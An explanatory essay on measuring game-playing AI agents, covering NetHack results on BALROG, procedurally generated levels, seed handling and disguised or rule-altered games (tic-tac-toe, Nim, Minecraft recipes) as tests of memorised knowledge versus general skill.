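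The BALROG leaderboard's headline percentage can also mislead, because Paglieri and colleagues average it over all the games in the suite. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a headline score of 32.64%, while no model averaged more than 1.57% on NetHack. Readers can therefore infer very little about a model's NetHack performance from a claim that it "scores 50% on BALROG".

### Five attempts at the same dungeon

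PRO-LONG's software writes every observation, action and result into a text file. A coding agent, meaning a model that can run commands and write programs, searches the file with ordinary text search or Python. Fox and colleagues compared this setup with the same coding agent without the file. This control agent could still see up to about 250,000 tokens of recent context and write its own notes.

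In both versions the agent sends up to 30 actions at a time. The software interrupts the batch if the character takes damage, changes level or meets a new monster. An episode ends when the character dies or after 20,000 actions.

The experiment's unit is a "lifetime" of five episodes that one agent plays in a row on the same seed. The record carries over between episodes, and at each restart the prompt tells the agent that the seed is the same and that it should use what it learned before. Fox and colleagues took the best score so far after each episode of a lifetime, then averaged over lifetimes at each episode count.

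Every agent was weak on the first episode, and the record helped only modestly. After five episodes, GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% with the record and 13.5% without it, over ten lifetimes each. Kimi K3, in a much simpler harness, averaged 11.3% with the record and 5.1% without it, over 15 lifetimes each.

Part of that rise would occur even if the agents learned nothing, because the best of five tries is usually better than one try. Suppose each episode independently has a one-in-five chance of scoring 20% and otherwise scores 2%. The average score is then 5.6%. The chance that at least one of five episodes scores 20% is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, so the best of five averages about 14%.

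The control agent also gets five tries, which only partly corrects for this. Suppose the control has a one in ten chance of a good episode, so that it averages 3.8% per episode and about 9.4% for its best of five. The gap between the two agents is then 1.8 points after one episode and 4.7 after five, even though neither has learned anything. A gap that widens with more attempts is therefore weak evidence of learning.

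Comparing average scores on the first and fifth episodes would avoid the problem. The individual lifetimes give some of this information. Several lifetimes with the record scored below 5% in the first one or two episodes and later reached 20% to 40%, while most without it stayed near the bottom. For Kimi K3, the highest score in any lifetime rose from 12.6% to 37.9% in the fourth and fifth episodes. That looks like learning, but a few late jumps could also be luck because NetHack scores vary so much.

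If the agents did learn, they may have become better at NetHack in general or only learned the details of one dungeon. The record of a first attempt can show where the stairs are, where a useful wand was lying and which monster killed the character, none of which helps in another dungeon. Other lessons, such as fleeing earlier when health is low, would carry over.

How much of the dungeon repeats between attempts is uncertain. NetHack builds each level when the player first enters it, and fights and level-building draw on the same stream of random numbers. Unless the software fixes the levels separately, an agent that plays its opening differently may find a different second level. The first level and the disguises of unidentified items repeat in any case, so a pink potion that heals in the first attempt will also heal in the fifth.

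An evaluator could settle the matter by adding a sixth episode on a new seed, with the record kept, and comparing it with a fresh agent's first episode on that seed. Suppose agents average 5% on their first episode, 20% on their fifth and 9% on the sixth, and fresh agents average 5% on the new seed. Then 4 of the 15 points gained reflect learning that applies to NetHack in general, and the other 11 are specific to the old dungeon. The scores would have to be averaged over many lifetimes, since one easy map could outweigh a difference of this size. The answer affects how to read the 40.8%, which is the best result among agents that had up to four rehearsals. The 25.66% is the figure to compare with other people's single runs.

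Even the agent that scored 25.66% had help that the 2024 agents lacked. Its prompt included warnings never to take the up staircase on level 1 and to eat only newly killed or known-safe corpses, which answer two of the five quiz questions. Both coding agents had these warnings, so the comparison between them is fair.

Agents given repeated attempts don't always improve. Epoch AI had models play a card game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times and found that they didn't get better at basic tactics, such as avoiding fatigue, which uses up the player's deck. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

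### Planning, map reading or memory

Short memory is an obvious possible cause of the early deaths. The 2024 agents saw 16 observations, and the prompt included the character's health and possessions only for the current one. Prompts were kept short because the text of one human game can exceed 700,000 tokens.

The first episodes in the experiment by Fox and colleagues count against this explanation. They ran BALROG's standard agent on the same models as their own agents. It did poorly, but so did the coding agent with 250,000 tokens of context, and the full record added only a little. Memory helped mainly across episodes, when the agent could look back on earlier deaths. So, at least for recent models, a longer memory does little to keep a character alive in the first episode.

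*AutoMem* (2026) isolates memory in another way. It trains a small add-on to the model to handle memory and leaves the model that plays the game unchanged. BALROG's NetHack is one of its three test games. Any gain can't come from improvements to the playing model, but it could still include some domain knowledge, because learning what to write down in NetHack means learning something about what matters in the game.

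Poor map reading is harder to rule out. The agents received a text description and a map drawn in typed characters. Paglieri and colleagues saw them get cornered in fights where they needed to use corridors to avoid being surrounded. Adding a picture did not change GPT-4o's average of 0.37%, but that average rests on one run in five, so it could hardly show a difference. Glyphbox handles path-finding in software, and its best run was far above anything from 2024, but it also used a much newer model, GPT-5.2. Only a run of GPT-5.2 without those tools could show how much they helped.

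The best evidence about planning comes from MiniHack, a set of short tasks built on the NetHack engine that take around a hundred steps. In Boxoban, one of these tasks, the player must push four boulders onto four marked spots, and a careless push can leave a boulder stuck for good. This requires almost no knowledge of NetHack and little memory, yet no model solved any of the Boxoban puzzles in 2024. Models also failed every time at the quests, which require using an item such as a wand of cold to cross a river of lava.

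That is consistent with poor planning, as is the lead of o1-preview, which reasons at length before it acts. But an agent that misreads where the boulders are will fail at Boxoban however well it plans. An evaluator can easily check for this by asking the model to list where the boulders are and which pushes are available in a given position. If the list is right and the agent still jams a boulder into a corner, poor planning is the better explanation.

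When Paglieri and colleagues wrote, the strongest NetHack agent was still a set of handwritten rules, and neural networks trained on billions of examples of play had made very limited progress. A rule-based program contains its makers' knowledge of the game and checks its rules every turn, including whether food is safe to eat. This suggests that a language model could get a good deal further by more reliably using what it already knows, though a program written by experts may also contain a few things the model doesn't know.

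The explanation may also have changed since 2024. In one game that Fox and colleagues describe, a troll had reduced the character to 11 of its 40 health points, and the agent zapped the troll with a wand of polymorph, which turns a monster into some other creature. The researchers picked out this one example, but it shows the agent using recalled knowledge at the right moment. An agent that lives long enough to meet trolls may die for different reasons from one that walked out of the dungeon in its first few moves.

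## Randomly generated maps and levels as a control

Many tests of agents generate a new map for every run, as NetHack does, so that no model can have seen it beforehand. In this method, called procedural generation, an algorithm builds each map or level from a seed, while the rules stay the same. The seed starts a random-number generator, and the algorithm uses the resulting numbers to decide where things go.

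*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) uses a game with randomly generated mazes. The generator picks a size between 3 and 25 cells a side and puts a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells. It then goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall if the cells on either side aren't yet connected. Every cell ends up connected to every other, so every maze has a route to the goal. The agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and has to find the route by exploring.

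When a maze is generated at the start of a run, an agent can't benefit from a memorised map, a walkthrough (a step-by-step guide to a game that is the same every time) or a list of key presses that won an earlier game.

Games with a fixed story don't have this protection. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test built on such adventure games, asked two models ten questions about particular situations in the games. Three of GPT-4o's answers showed signs of contamination or hallucination, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's showed none. The contamination helped GPT-4o little, since it still played worse than Claude. In one case it knew what to do but failed to do it in the game.

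### What a new map leaves in place

NetHack's level layouts, the location of the Oracle (a character who gives advice), the arrangement of side branches such as the Gnomish Mines and the player's starting possessions vary from game to game. But NetHack has more than 450 items and 580 types of monster, and their properties are the same in every dungeon.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. To descend, the player has to get past Medusa, whose gaze kills at once and who lives on an island surrounded by water. A player can survive by covering the character's eyes with a towel, or kill Medusa by holding up a mirror. Greasing the character's armour stops a kraken in the water from getting a grip. These methods work on every seed, and a model can learn them by reading.

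Küttler and colleagues describe the advice on the NetHack Wiki as "general in nature", because a step-by-step guide to a random dungeon is impossible. So the wiki mostly records knowledge that still applies when the seed changes.

Paglieri and colleagues write that their suite is "difficult to solve through simple memorization" because all its environments are procedurally generated and an agent is unlikely to meet the same one twice. They add that this prevents test material from leaking into training. The claim holds for memory of particular maps, but not for memory of rules, item properties and strategy. Their own quiz showed that models remember a good deal of this about NetHack.

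Crafter, the Minecraft-like game in the suite, has a new map on each seed but the same recipes, which the prompt lists for every agent. The prompt doesn't tell the agent to build a shelter before dark. A model that has read about Minecraft may already know to do this, and it is good advice on any map.

The claim is weakest for the suite's puzzle game, Baba Is AI, in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks. Each model played each of the 40 puzzles on five seeds. In one puzzle, the agent has to break up the rule "wall is stop", build the rule "door is win" and walk to the door. If a new seed only moves the blocks, a player who remembers that plan still has most of the solution.

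*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) shows how far general strategy carries from one dungeon to another. In its experiment, 14 language models could call 78 small programs written for common NetHack tasks, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range and escaping in an emergency. Average progression rose from 0.69% with ordinary game commands to 1.98% with the programs. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with the programs and 3% without them. The programs contain no maps, so any knowledge built into them is general. Knowledge doesn't explain the whole gain, because a model that calls "explore" makes far fewer decisions than one that chooses every step, and so has fewer chances to go wrong.

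### From replayed key presses to unseen levels

The case for random levels came from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a game by trial and error from rewards. For years the standard test was a collection of Atari games with no randomness, so each game always began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed what this allowed. Their program, the Brute, ignores the screen. It stores the sequences of actions it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own test it scored 6,909 on Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen. It did far worse than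 DQN on some games, such as Freeway, where it scored 1.1 against DQN's 32.2.

Their remedy was sticky actions, meaning that at each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, then runs as planned with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 315. The Brute's score on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. On Space Invaders the Brute's score dropped from 1,432 to 148, and DQN's didn't drop. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training such agents, uses sticky actions by default.

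Random starting positions are a weaker fix, because everything after the start is still predictable and a program like the Brute can still do well.

Sticky actions force an agent to respond to the screen, but they don't stop it from memorizing a single level. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) trained agents on one level of a Zelda-like game. The agents came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others. Training on four levels helped only a little.

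To measure the problem, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, then tested all of them on levels they had never seen. Only the coin earns a reward, so the score amounts to the percentage of levels finished. The table gives results for two sizes of neural network.

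| Levels in training | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels lost a third of their apparent skill on new levels. The gap between training and new levels had almost closed with 16,000 training levels, but the number needed to close it varies a lot between games. In the random mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels still scored 99.2 on those levels and 87.5 on new ones.

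*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the measurement to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen levels. The standard test uses 500 training levels.

In another Procgen experiment, agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels, as they effectively do in Atari games, with each success leading to the next level. The agents became competent on the first several levels in most games. When levels were then shuffled in at random, the results showed that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game in general.

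### Playing the levels versus reading about the game

These agents began with no knowledge of the game and learned everything from the training levels, so the gap in performance between old and new levels measured how much of their skill was tied to the levels they had practised on. A language model usually hasn't played any of the levels, but it has read about the game, and what it read applies equally to old and new seeds.

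Suppose a model averages 20% on NetHack dungeons whose maps people have posted online and 20% on newly generated ones. The evaluator can conclude that it isn't using remembered maps. But if the same model would average 5% without its knowledge of NetHack, then 15 of the 20 points depend on that knowledge, and comparing the two averages can't detect this.

The older problem returns when developers train language models inside the test environments, as some now do. Cupiał and colleagues, for instance, trained two small models on NetHack. *Tev* (2026) reports on 1,170 generated environments for training agents on computer tasks, and on two checks for overlap with the test tasks. One compares hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each environment's contents. The other searches the instructions for shared runs of 13 words, and it found none. The same search found 156 shared runs between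 two of the test sets, so it can detect overlap.

Passing the hash check is good evidence that nobody copied the test tasks. But changing a single file name changes the hash, so two environments can pass and still have the same solution.

### Choosing and guarding the seeds

An evaluator should draw separate development and test seeds. Developers write their prompts and fix bugs on the development seeds, then run the finished agent once on the test seeds. The split matters even if nobody trains the model, because developers choose between prompts by looking at scores. Suppose ten prompts each have a true average score of 5%, and the average over a handful of seeds has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 8% on the seeds used to choose it, but about 5% on new ones. Machado and colleagues make the same point about picking the best version of an agent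 during training, and recommend a second, independent evaluation.

The evaluator should publish the generator, so that others can see what varies and make their own levels, but keep the test seeds private until the results are out. The seeds should come from a large range, because an agent trained on seeds 0 to 999 has already seen every level in a test that uses seeds 0 to 4. CoinRun has 2³² possible seeds, about 4.3 billion. The agent trained on unlimited levels saw about 2 million of them, so the chance that it had practised on any given test level was roughly 1 in 2,000. Once the test seeds are public, the next round of testing needs new ones.

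Publishing the generator also has a drawback, because anyone can then produce endless practice material. *EMemBench* (2026), which generates questions about an agent's own play, acknowledges that a model could learn the patterns of a fixed generator even if no particular question leaks.

Before using the seeds, the evaluator has to check that the levels are solvable. The maze game's generator makes only solvable levels. In other games, checking takes a solver program or a strong player, and Procgen's developers say only that they believe more than 99% of levels in each game are solvable. If 10% of levels were impossible, an agent that finished 63% of all levels would have finished 70% of the solvable ones.

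The levels should also be similar in difficulty. Paglieri and colleagues partly controlled for this in their text adventures by dropping treasure hunts that an ideal player could finish in 20 steps or fewer and by setting the shortest route in a coin-finding game to 20 steps. CoinRun's generator gives each level a difficulty from 1 to 3, so an evaluator could draw the same number of levels at each difficulty.

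An agent should play each test seed only once. Küttler and colleagues ban reloading a saved game after a mistake, which amounts to replaying the seed from the middle. Reusing a seed makes sense only to test whether the agent can learn that map, as when Fox and colleagues gave agents five attempts at one dungeon.

Küttler and colleagues ask researchers to report an average over 1,000 episodes on unseen seeds, along with the character played and the number of seeds used in training. Evaluators of language models rarely run nearly that many episodes, probably because of the price. In the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, an episode with ordinary commands cost $4.35 on average across the 14 models. Judging by the spread, one or two very expensive models raised that average far above the cost of most models. Running one of the expensive models for 1,000 episodes would cost well over $4,350.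 With the ready-made programs, the average fell to $0.59 an episode.

### Landmarks, narrow generators and uneven seeds

Generators often produce the same landmarks every time. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right looks the same as one that has learned to look for coins. Testing on new levels wouldn't separate the two unless the evaluator moved the coin. NetHack always has Medusa's Island, so remembered advice about using towels and mirrors against Medusa is still useful on newly generated maps.

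A generator may also produce levels that vary too little. Justesen and colleagues found that agents' performance on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the generator in MineRL, a Minecraft competition, as more restricted than Procgen's. An evaluator can roughly gauge the variety by running a program that ignores the screen, much like the Brute, on a few hundred seeds. If a fixed list of actions does well on many of them, the levels are too alike to test much.

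Too much variation in difficulty also causes problems. Levels in CoinRun and Procgen differ widely in difficulty. In NetHack, difficulty depends on the type of character as well, so Küttler and colleagues trained separate agents to play as a monk, a valkyrie, a wizard and a tourist.

Suppose a quarter of dungeons are easy, and an agent averages 12% on those and 2% on the rest. Its true average is 4.5%. A test on five seeds has about a 24% chance of including no easy dungeons, which would give a score near 2%. It has about a 10% chance of including three or more, which would give a score of about 8% or higher. Testing agents on the same seeds makes the comparison fairer, but their scores will still all be too high or too low together. With 1,000 seeds, the mix of easy and hard dungeons would typically move the average by less than 0.15 points.

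## Changing the names or the rules of a known game

The NetHack Wiki stays accurate when the game generates a new dungeon, so testing an agent on random maps can't measure how much it depends on knowledge from the wiki. To measure that, an evaluator has to make the knowledge wrong or harder to use, for example by changing the game's rules or names.

One option is a disguised game, which keeps the rules of a known game but changes its names and look. NetHack might become a game about a diver exploring a wreck, with new names for every creature, tool and command, all of which behave as before. The model's knowledge of NetHack is still correct, but the model can use it only if it works out that it is playing NetHack.

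The other way is to keep the familiar names but change some of the rules, for example by making rotten food restore health. The names still identify the game to the model, but some of its prior knowledge of the game is now false.

### What a drop in score means

An agent may do worse on a disguised game because it relied on the original name or look to recall a strategy that it couldn't work out from the rules alone. The disguise may also have made the game harder to read, or the new story may have suggested bad moves. An unchanged score is ambiguous too, because the agent may not have needed a remembered strategy or may have recognised the game despite the disguise. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the agent recognised the game.

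An agent's score can drop for three reasons when a game's rules are changed. The agent may lack a fact that used to help it. It may keep acting on the old fact, which can be worse than having no fact at all. The new rules may also make the game harder for any player. If the score doesn't change, the agent may have adapted, or it may have died before the changed rule came up.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to announce the change. If the prompt states the new rules, the test measures whether the agent follows them despite its habits from the original game. If the prompt leaves them out, the agent has to notice from its own failures that something is wrong, so the test also measures learning during the run.

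### People playing without the usual cues

The clearest measurements of how disguising a game affects play come from human players. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, wrote a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, collects a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways without changing its layout or goal. A new group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The players were told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

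| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn with misleading meanings | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Real objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
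| All of these cues hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

In the version with misleading meanings, the enemy and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. Comparing this version with the plain-block version separates the effect of missing knowledge from that of wrong knowledge. Removing the meanings added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and replacing them with false ones added another 1.8 minutes. The second increase is less certain than the first, but was statistically significant at the 5% level.

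These people had never seen the game before, so what they could no longer use was general knowledge, such as that keys open doors and that spikes hurt. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Removing every familiar word from a game also keeps a language model from using its general knowledge, so an evaluator who wants to remove only the memory of one game should replace its names with other meaningful names that fit the rules.

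The redrawn games might also have been visually harder. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a program that starts with no knowledge of the world on a smaller version of the game. It needed about the same number of moves with or without the objects' meanings, which suggests that people were slower because they could no longer use their knowledge. The control wasn't perfect. When objects that worked alike no longer looked alike, the program took nearly twice as many moves, probably because its type of neural network inherently tends to treat similar images similarly. The averages also covered only successful training runs.

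Prior knowledge can also hurt when nobody has tampered with it. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the goal was to reach the princess, and went straight to her, which ended the game. The empty space contained hidden rewards, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

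The best-known early test of this kind for language models is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed a condition in each. The models added two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, worked with a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. In the card game SET, the player looks for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of their features, and the changed version reversed this rule for one feature. These are rule-altered tasks, and the prompt stated the new rule.

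A model can fail such a task because it ignored or misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question about each rule. They asked which number comes after a given one in base 9, and where the knights and bishops stood in the chess task. A model that answers these correctly but still gets the main task wrong probably did not misread the rule.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all did consistently worse on the changed tasks, and in arithmetic some results fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most scores stayed above chance, so the models had some general skill. They also did better when the changed conditions were more common in practice. In arithmetic, they scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it.

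Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the changed tasks may not have been equally hard. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 uses one more digit symbol. A model asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it. Some of the lost accuracy would then reflect a longer task. The training data may also include the changed versions, which would make the gap in accuracy look too small.

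These results are weak evidence about today's models, which are three years newer, and about long runs of actions, since the tasks called for single answers. The design is still worth copying, especially the comprehension questions. On a task about map directions, GPT-4 was the most accurate under normal conditions but lost the most accuracy when the directions changed, while PaLM 2 started out less accurate and lost the least. A ranking of models on a familiar game may therefore not hold on an altered one, though on most tasks the stronger models stayed ahead.

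### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) applied the other intervention, the disguise, to agents playing whole games. Nine models played 100 games of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent in each of five versions, one of them the standard game. A program can calculate the best moves in such a small game, so the score was the share of moves that were among the best available, excluding positions where every legal move was equally good.

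The mildest disguise dropped the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W. In another, two players took turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that added up to 15 won. This is tic-tac-toe without a board, because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square, a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version added 5 to every number, so the winning total became 30. The last version was a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, with each jump length available only once.

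Rada and Lisý also counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning named tic-tac-toe. This table gives the percentages for the standard game and the two hardest disguises.

| Model | Best moves, standard game | Best moves, numbers plus 5 | Named the game, numbers plus 5 | Best moves, river story | Named the game, river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 78.5 | 42.4 | 84.4 | 48.2 |
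| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 25.6 | 70.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 77.9 | 53.9 | 83.5 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 97.1 | 58.1 | 95.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 100 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 98.6 | 63.3 | 72.1 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 43.5 | 99.1 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 | 97.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 27.7 | 95.9 | 76.4 |

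Rada and Lisý conclude that play was largely unchanged, and that the models' mistakes come from poor reasoning about the position rather than faulty recall. The table supports this for most models. On the river story, seven of the nine changed by less than 7 points.

The other two got much worse, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite falling by about 25 points and Qwen 3.5 by about 23. If a game contains about two moves at which a mistake is possible, Flash Lite's share of faultless games would fall from 0.956², or 91%, which matches its 91 draws in 100 standard games, to 0.703², or 49%. These two models also named tic-tac-toe least often in the river story. They may have needed to recognise the game to play it well, but a simpler explanation is that the story confused them, so they played badly and also missed the resemblance. Flash Lite's results on the other hard disguise favour the simpler explanation,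 because it named the game in only a quarter of its summaries there and still played almost perfectly.

Counting how often a model names the game gives only a minimum estimate of recognition, since a model can recognise a game without naming it. The counts still showed that the milder disguises hid little. Qwen 3.5 named tic-tac-toe every time when only the markers and title had changed, and in 99.6% of cases with the plain magic square. Several models played better with the magic square than on the normal board. The magic square is itself a famous puzzle, so that disguise probably swapped one well-known game for another.

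Nim, in which players take stones from piles, gave similar results. Rada and Lisý used the version in which whoever takes the last stone loses, and disguised it as dimming light bulbs, adding stones up to fixed targets, and helping four characters escape across a grid. Adding stones had the largest effect. GPT-OSS chose the best move 98.0% of the time in ordinary Nim and 91.7% when adding stones, while the strongest models stayed at 99% or above.

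The models wrote much more when the game was disguised. GPT-5.4 used about 807 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,588 in the river story. Under a fixed token budget, an agent might run out of tokens in the disguised game and score lower even though its knowledge is the same. The evaluator should report token use next to the score, or set the budget high enough that no agent reaches it.

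The tic-tac-toe result can't be assumed to hold for NetHack or Minecraft. The rules of tic-tac-toe fit in a short prompt, and a player who knows them can in principle work out every move. NetHack has thousands of useful facts, and no prompt in these tests includes them all, so a disguise that really hid the game would take away far more knowledge.

### A new story is not neutral

The new names in a disguised game can change how an agent behaves. For *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) wrote three investigation games with the same stages, limits and types of action. In one the agent traces a disease outbreak, in another it fixes a fault in a company's computers, and in the third it solves a diamond theft. At each step the agent can read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move to another place.

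Across 1,890 sessions with three models, the agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. Reading more was associated with success in the computer story, but for two of the three models, talking more in the medical story and testing more in the crime story were associated with failure. The underlying games differed slightly, with five to seven characters and 12 to 15 documents, but these differences are probably too small to explain the whole pattern.

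An agent may do worse at a disguised game because of the game's new story. To check for this, an evaluator can write two or three disguises with unrelated stories. If the score drops in only one of them, as with the river story, the drop probably has more to do with that story than with whether the agent recognizes the game. A similar drop in all of them is better evidence that the agent relied on knowing the game.

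### Minecraft with altered recipes

Changing the rules works well in Minecraft because its items depend on one another. If a wooden pickaxe takes different materials from the ones a model remembers, the model can't mine stone or do anything that requires it until it discovers the change.

*ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) introduces an agent that assumes as little as possible about recipes. The agent tries an action several times while carrying every kind of item it has found so far, and a language model guesses which of those items the action needs. The agent then removes the suspected items one at a time and tries again. Suppose the model guesses that making planks takes a log and a crafting table. The agent finds that it can make planks without the table but not without the log, so it keeps only the log in the recipe.

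In the ordinary game, the agent Voyager, which writes and stores its own programs, got diamonds in two of three attempts of up to 200 steps. ADAM got them in all three. Yu and Lu then removed some requirements from the recipes and added others. ADAM still got diamonds, but none of the other agents got further than raw iron. Voyager, which had made iron tools in all three attempts at the ordinary game, made none with the new recipes.

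Three attempts per agent are enough to show a large effect but not to measure it precisely. ADAM's software also lets it start with items it has already discovered, instead of gathering them again, while it learns a recipe. This helped ADAM, but it is unrelated to giving up false beliefs.

Yu and Lu also swapped the language model inside ADAM and counted in how many of 35 cases the procedure ended with the correct recipe. To test the effect of extra knowledge, they trained some of the models further on questions and answers about Minecraft.

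| Language model inside ADAM | Correct, original recipes | Correct, altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B with extra Minecraft training | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B with extra Minecraft training | 5 | 0 |

With extra training, the larger Llama model did four cases better in the original game. In the altered game it did one case worse than the version without that training, so the extra knowledge no longer helped. GPT-4 Turbo did no worse in the altered game than in the original, though it may have known Minecraft well. It could read the results of ADAM's trials and rely on those instead of what it remembered. With only 35 cases per model, differences of one or two cases mean little.

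Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from false beliefs more directly in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*. Their agent, XENON, uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and keeps its beliefs about recipes and actions in a separate record that ordinary code updates. The record starts with the model's own guesses and three plans written by people. After each attempt the agent learns only whether it succeeded.

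The agent can try to get an item by mining, crafting or smelting. The code rules out an action for an item once the action has failed two more times than it has succeeded. When it has ruled out all three, it treats the recipe as wrong and replaces it with one copied from items with similar names that the agent has already made. The agent then tries the three actions again.

For the rule-altered test, Lee and colleagues used a text version of Minecraft in which every command works perfectly, so clumsy movement couldn't affect the score. They changed the required items, the required actions or both, and let each version of the agent play for 3,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of 67 recipes that the agent had exactly right at the end.

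| How the agent corrects itself | Original rules | Items altered | Actions altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code corrects recipes and actions | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Model corrects recipes, code corrects actions | 57 | 30 | 57 | 29 |
| Nothing corrects recipes, code corrects actions | 53 | 13 | 53 | 13 |
| Code corrects recipes, model corrects actions | 93 | 93 | 12 | 12 |
| Nothing corrects either | 46 | 13 | 19 | 11 |

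The full agent's score did not fall under the altered rules, while the agent that could not correct itself lost 35 points. Asking the language model to revise its own beliefs about recipes after each failure helped only partly, and that version still fell from 57% to 29%. When the model had to correct its beliefs about actions, the score fell from 93% to 12%. The language model is the same in every row, so these differences come from the software around it.

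An agent that can't obtain a basic material can't learn any recipe that uses it, so one false belief about an early step can block most of the later steps. The 81-point fall therefore doesn't mean that 81% of the agent's knowledge became false. For the same reason, two altered games with the same number of changed rules can produce very different drops, so the evaluator should publish which rules changed and what depends on them.

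The measure here is how many recipes the agent learned, not how many items it made, but the two are related. In ordinary Minecraft, XENON reached its goal in 79% of attempts when Lee and colleagues gave it the correct recipes, and in 54% when it had to learn them.

Lee and colleagues tested an adapted version of ADAM for comparison, and it did badly once they altered the actions. ADAM gathers every known material before trying anything new, so it got stuck when it could no longer gather them. Yu and Lu had altered recipes instead, which ADAM handles well. An agent that copes with one kind of altered rule may fail on another, so anyone who calls an agent "robust" to altered rules needs to specify the kind. XENON's likely weak point is that it borrows recipes from items with similar names, so it might fail if an evaluator gave the items meaningless names as well as new recipes.

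Some commercial games already provide this test. In the original Pokémon Red, guards block the roads into one city until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine. In FireRed, the 2004 remake, they want tea, which a woman in a neighbouring city gives to the player. An agent that mixes up guides to the two versions could spend hours searching the original for tea, which doesn't exist there. Running the same agent on both versions would show whether it makes this mistake, and the transcript would show how many times it fails before giving up the idea.

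### Subtracting the extra difficulty

Changed rules may make a game harder for everybody. The evaluator can allow for that with difference-in-differences, the same subtraction that separates memory from difficulty on old and new tasks. Here the evaluator compares the agent's change in score with that of a solver that has no stored knowledge of the game, such as a search program that reads the rules from the game's code and tries out possible moves.

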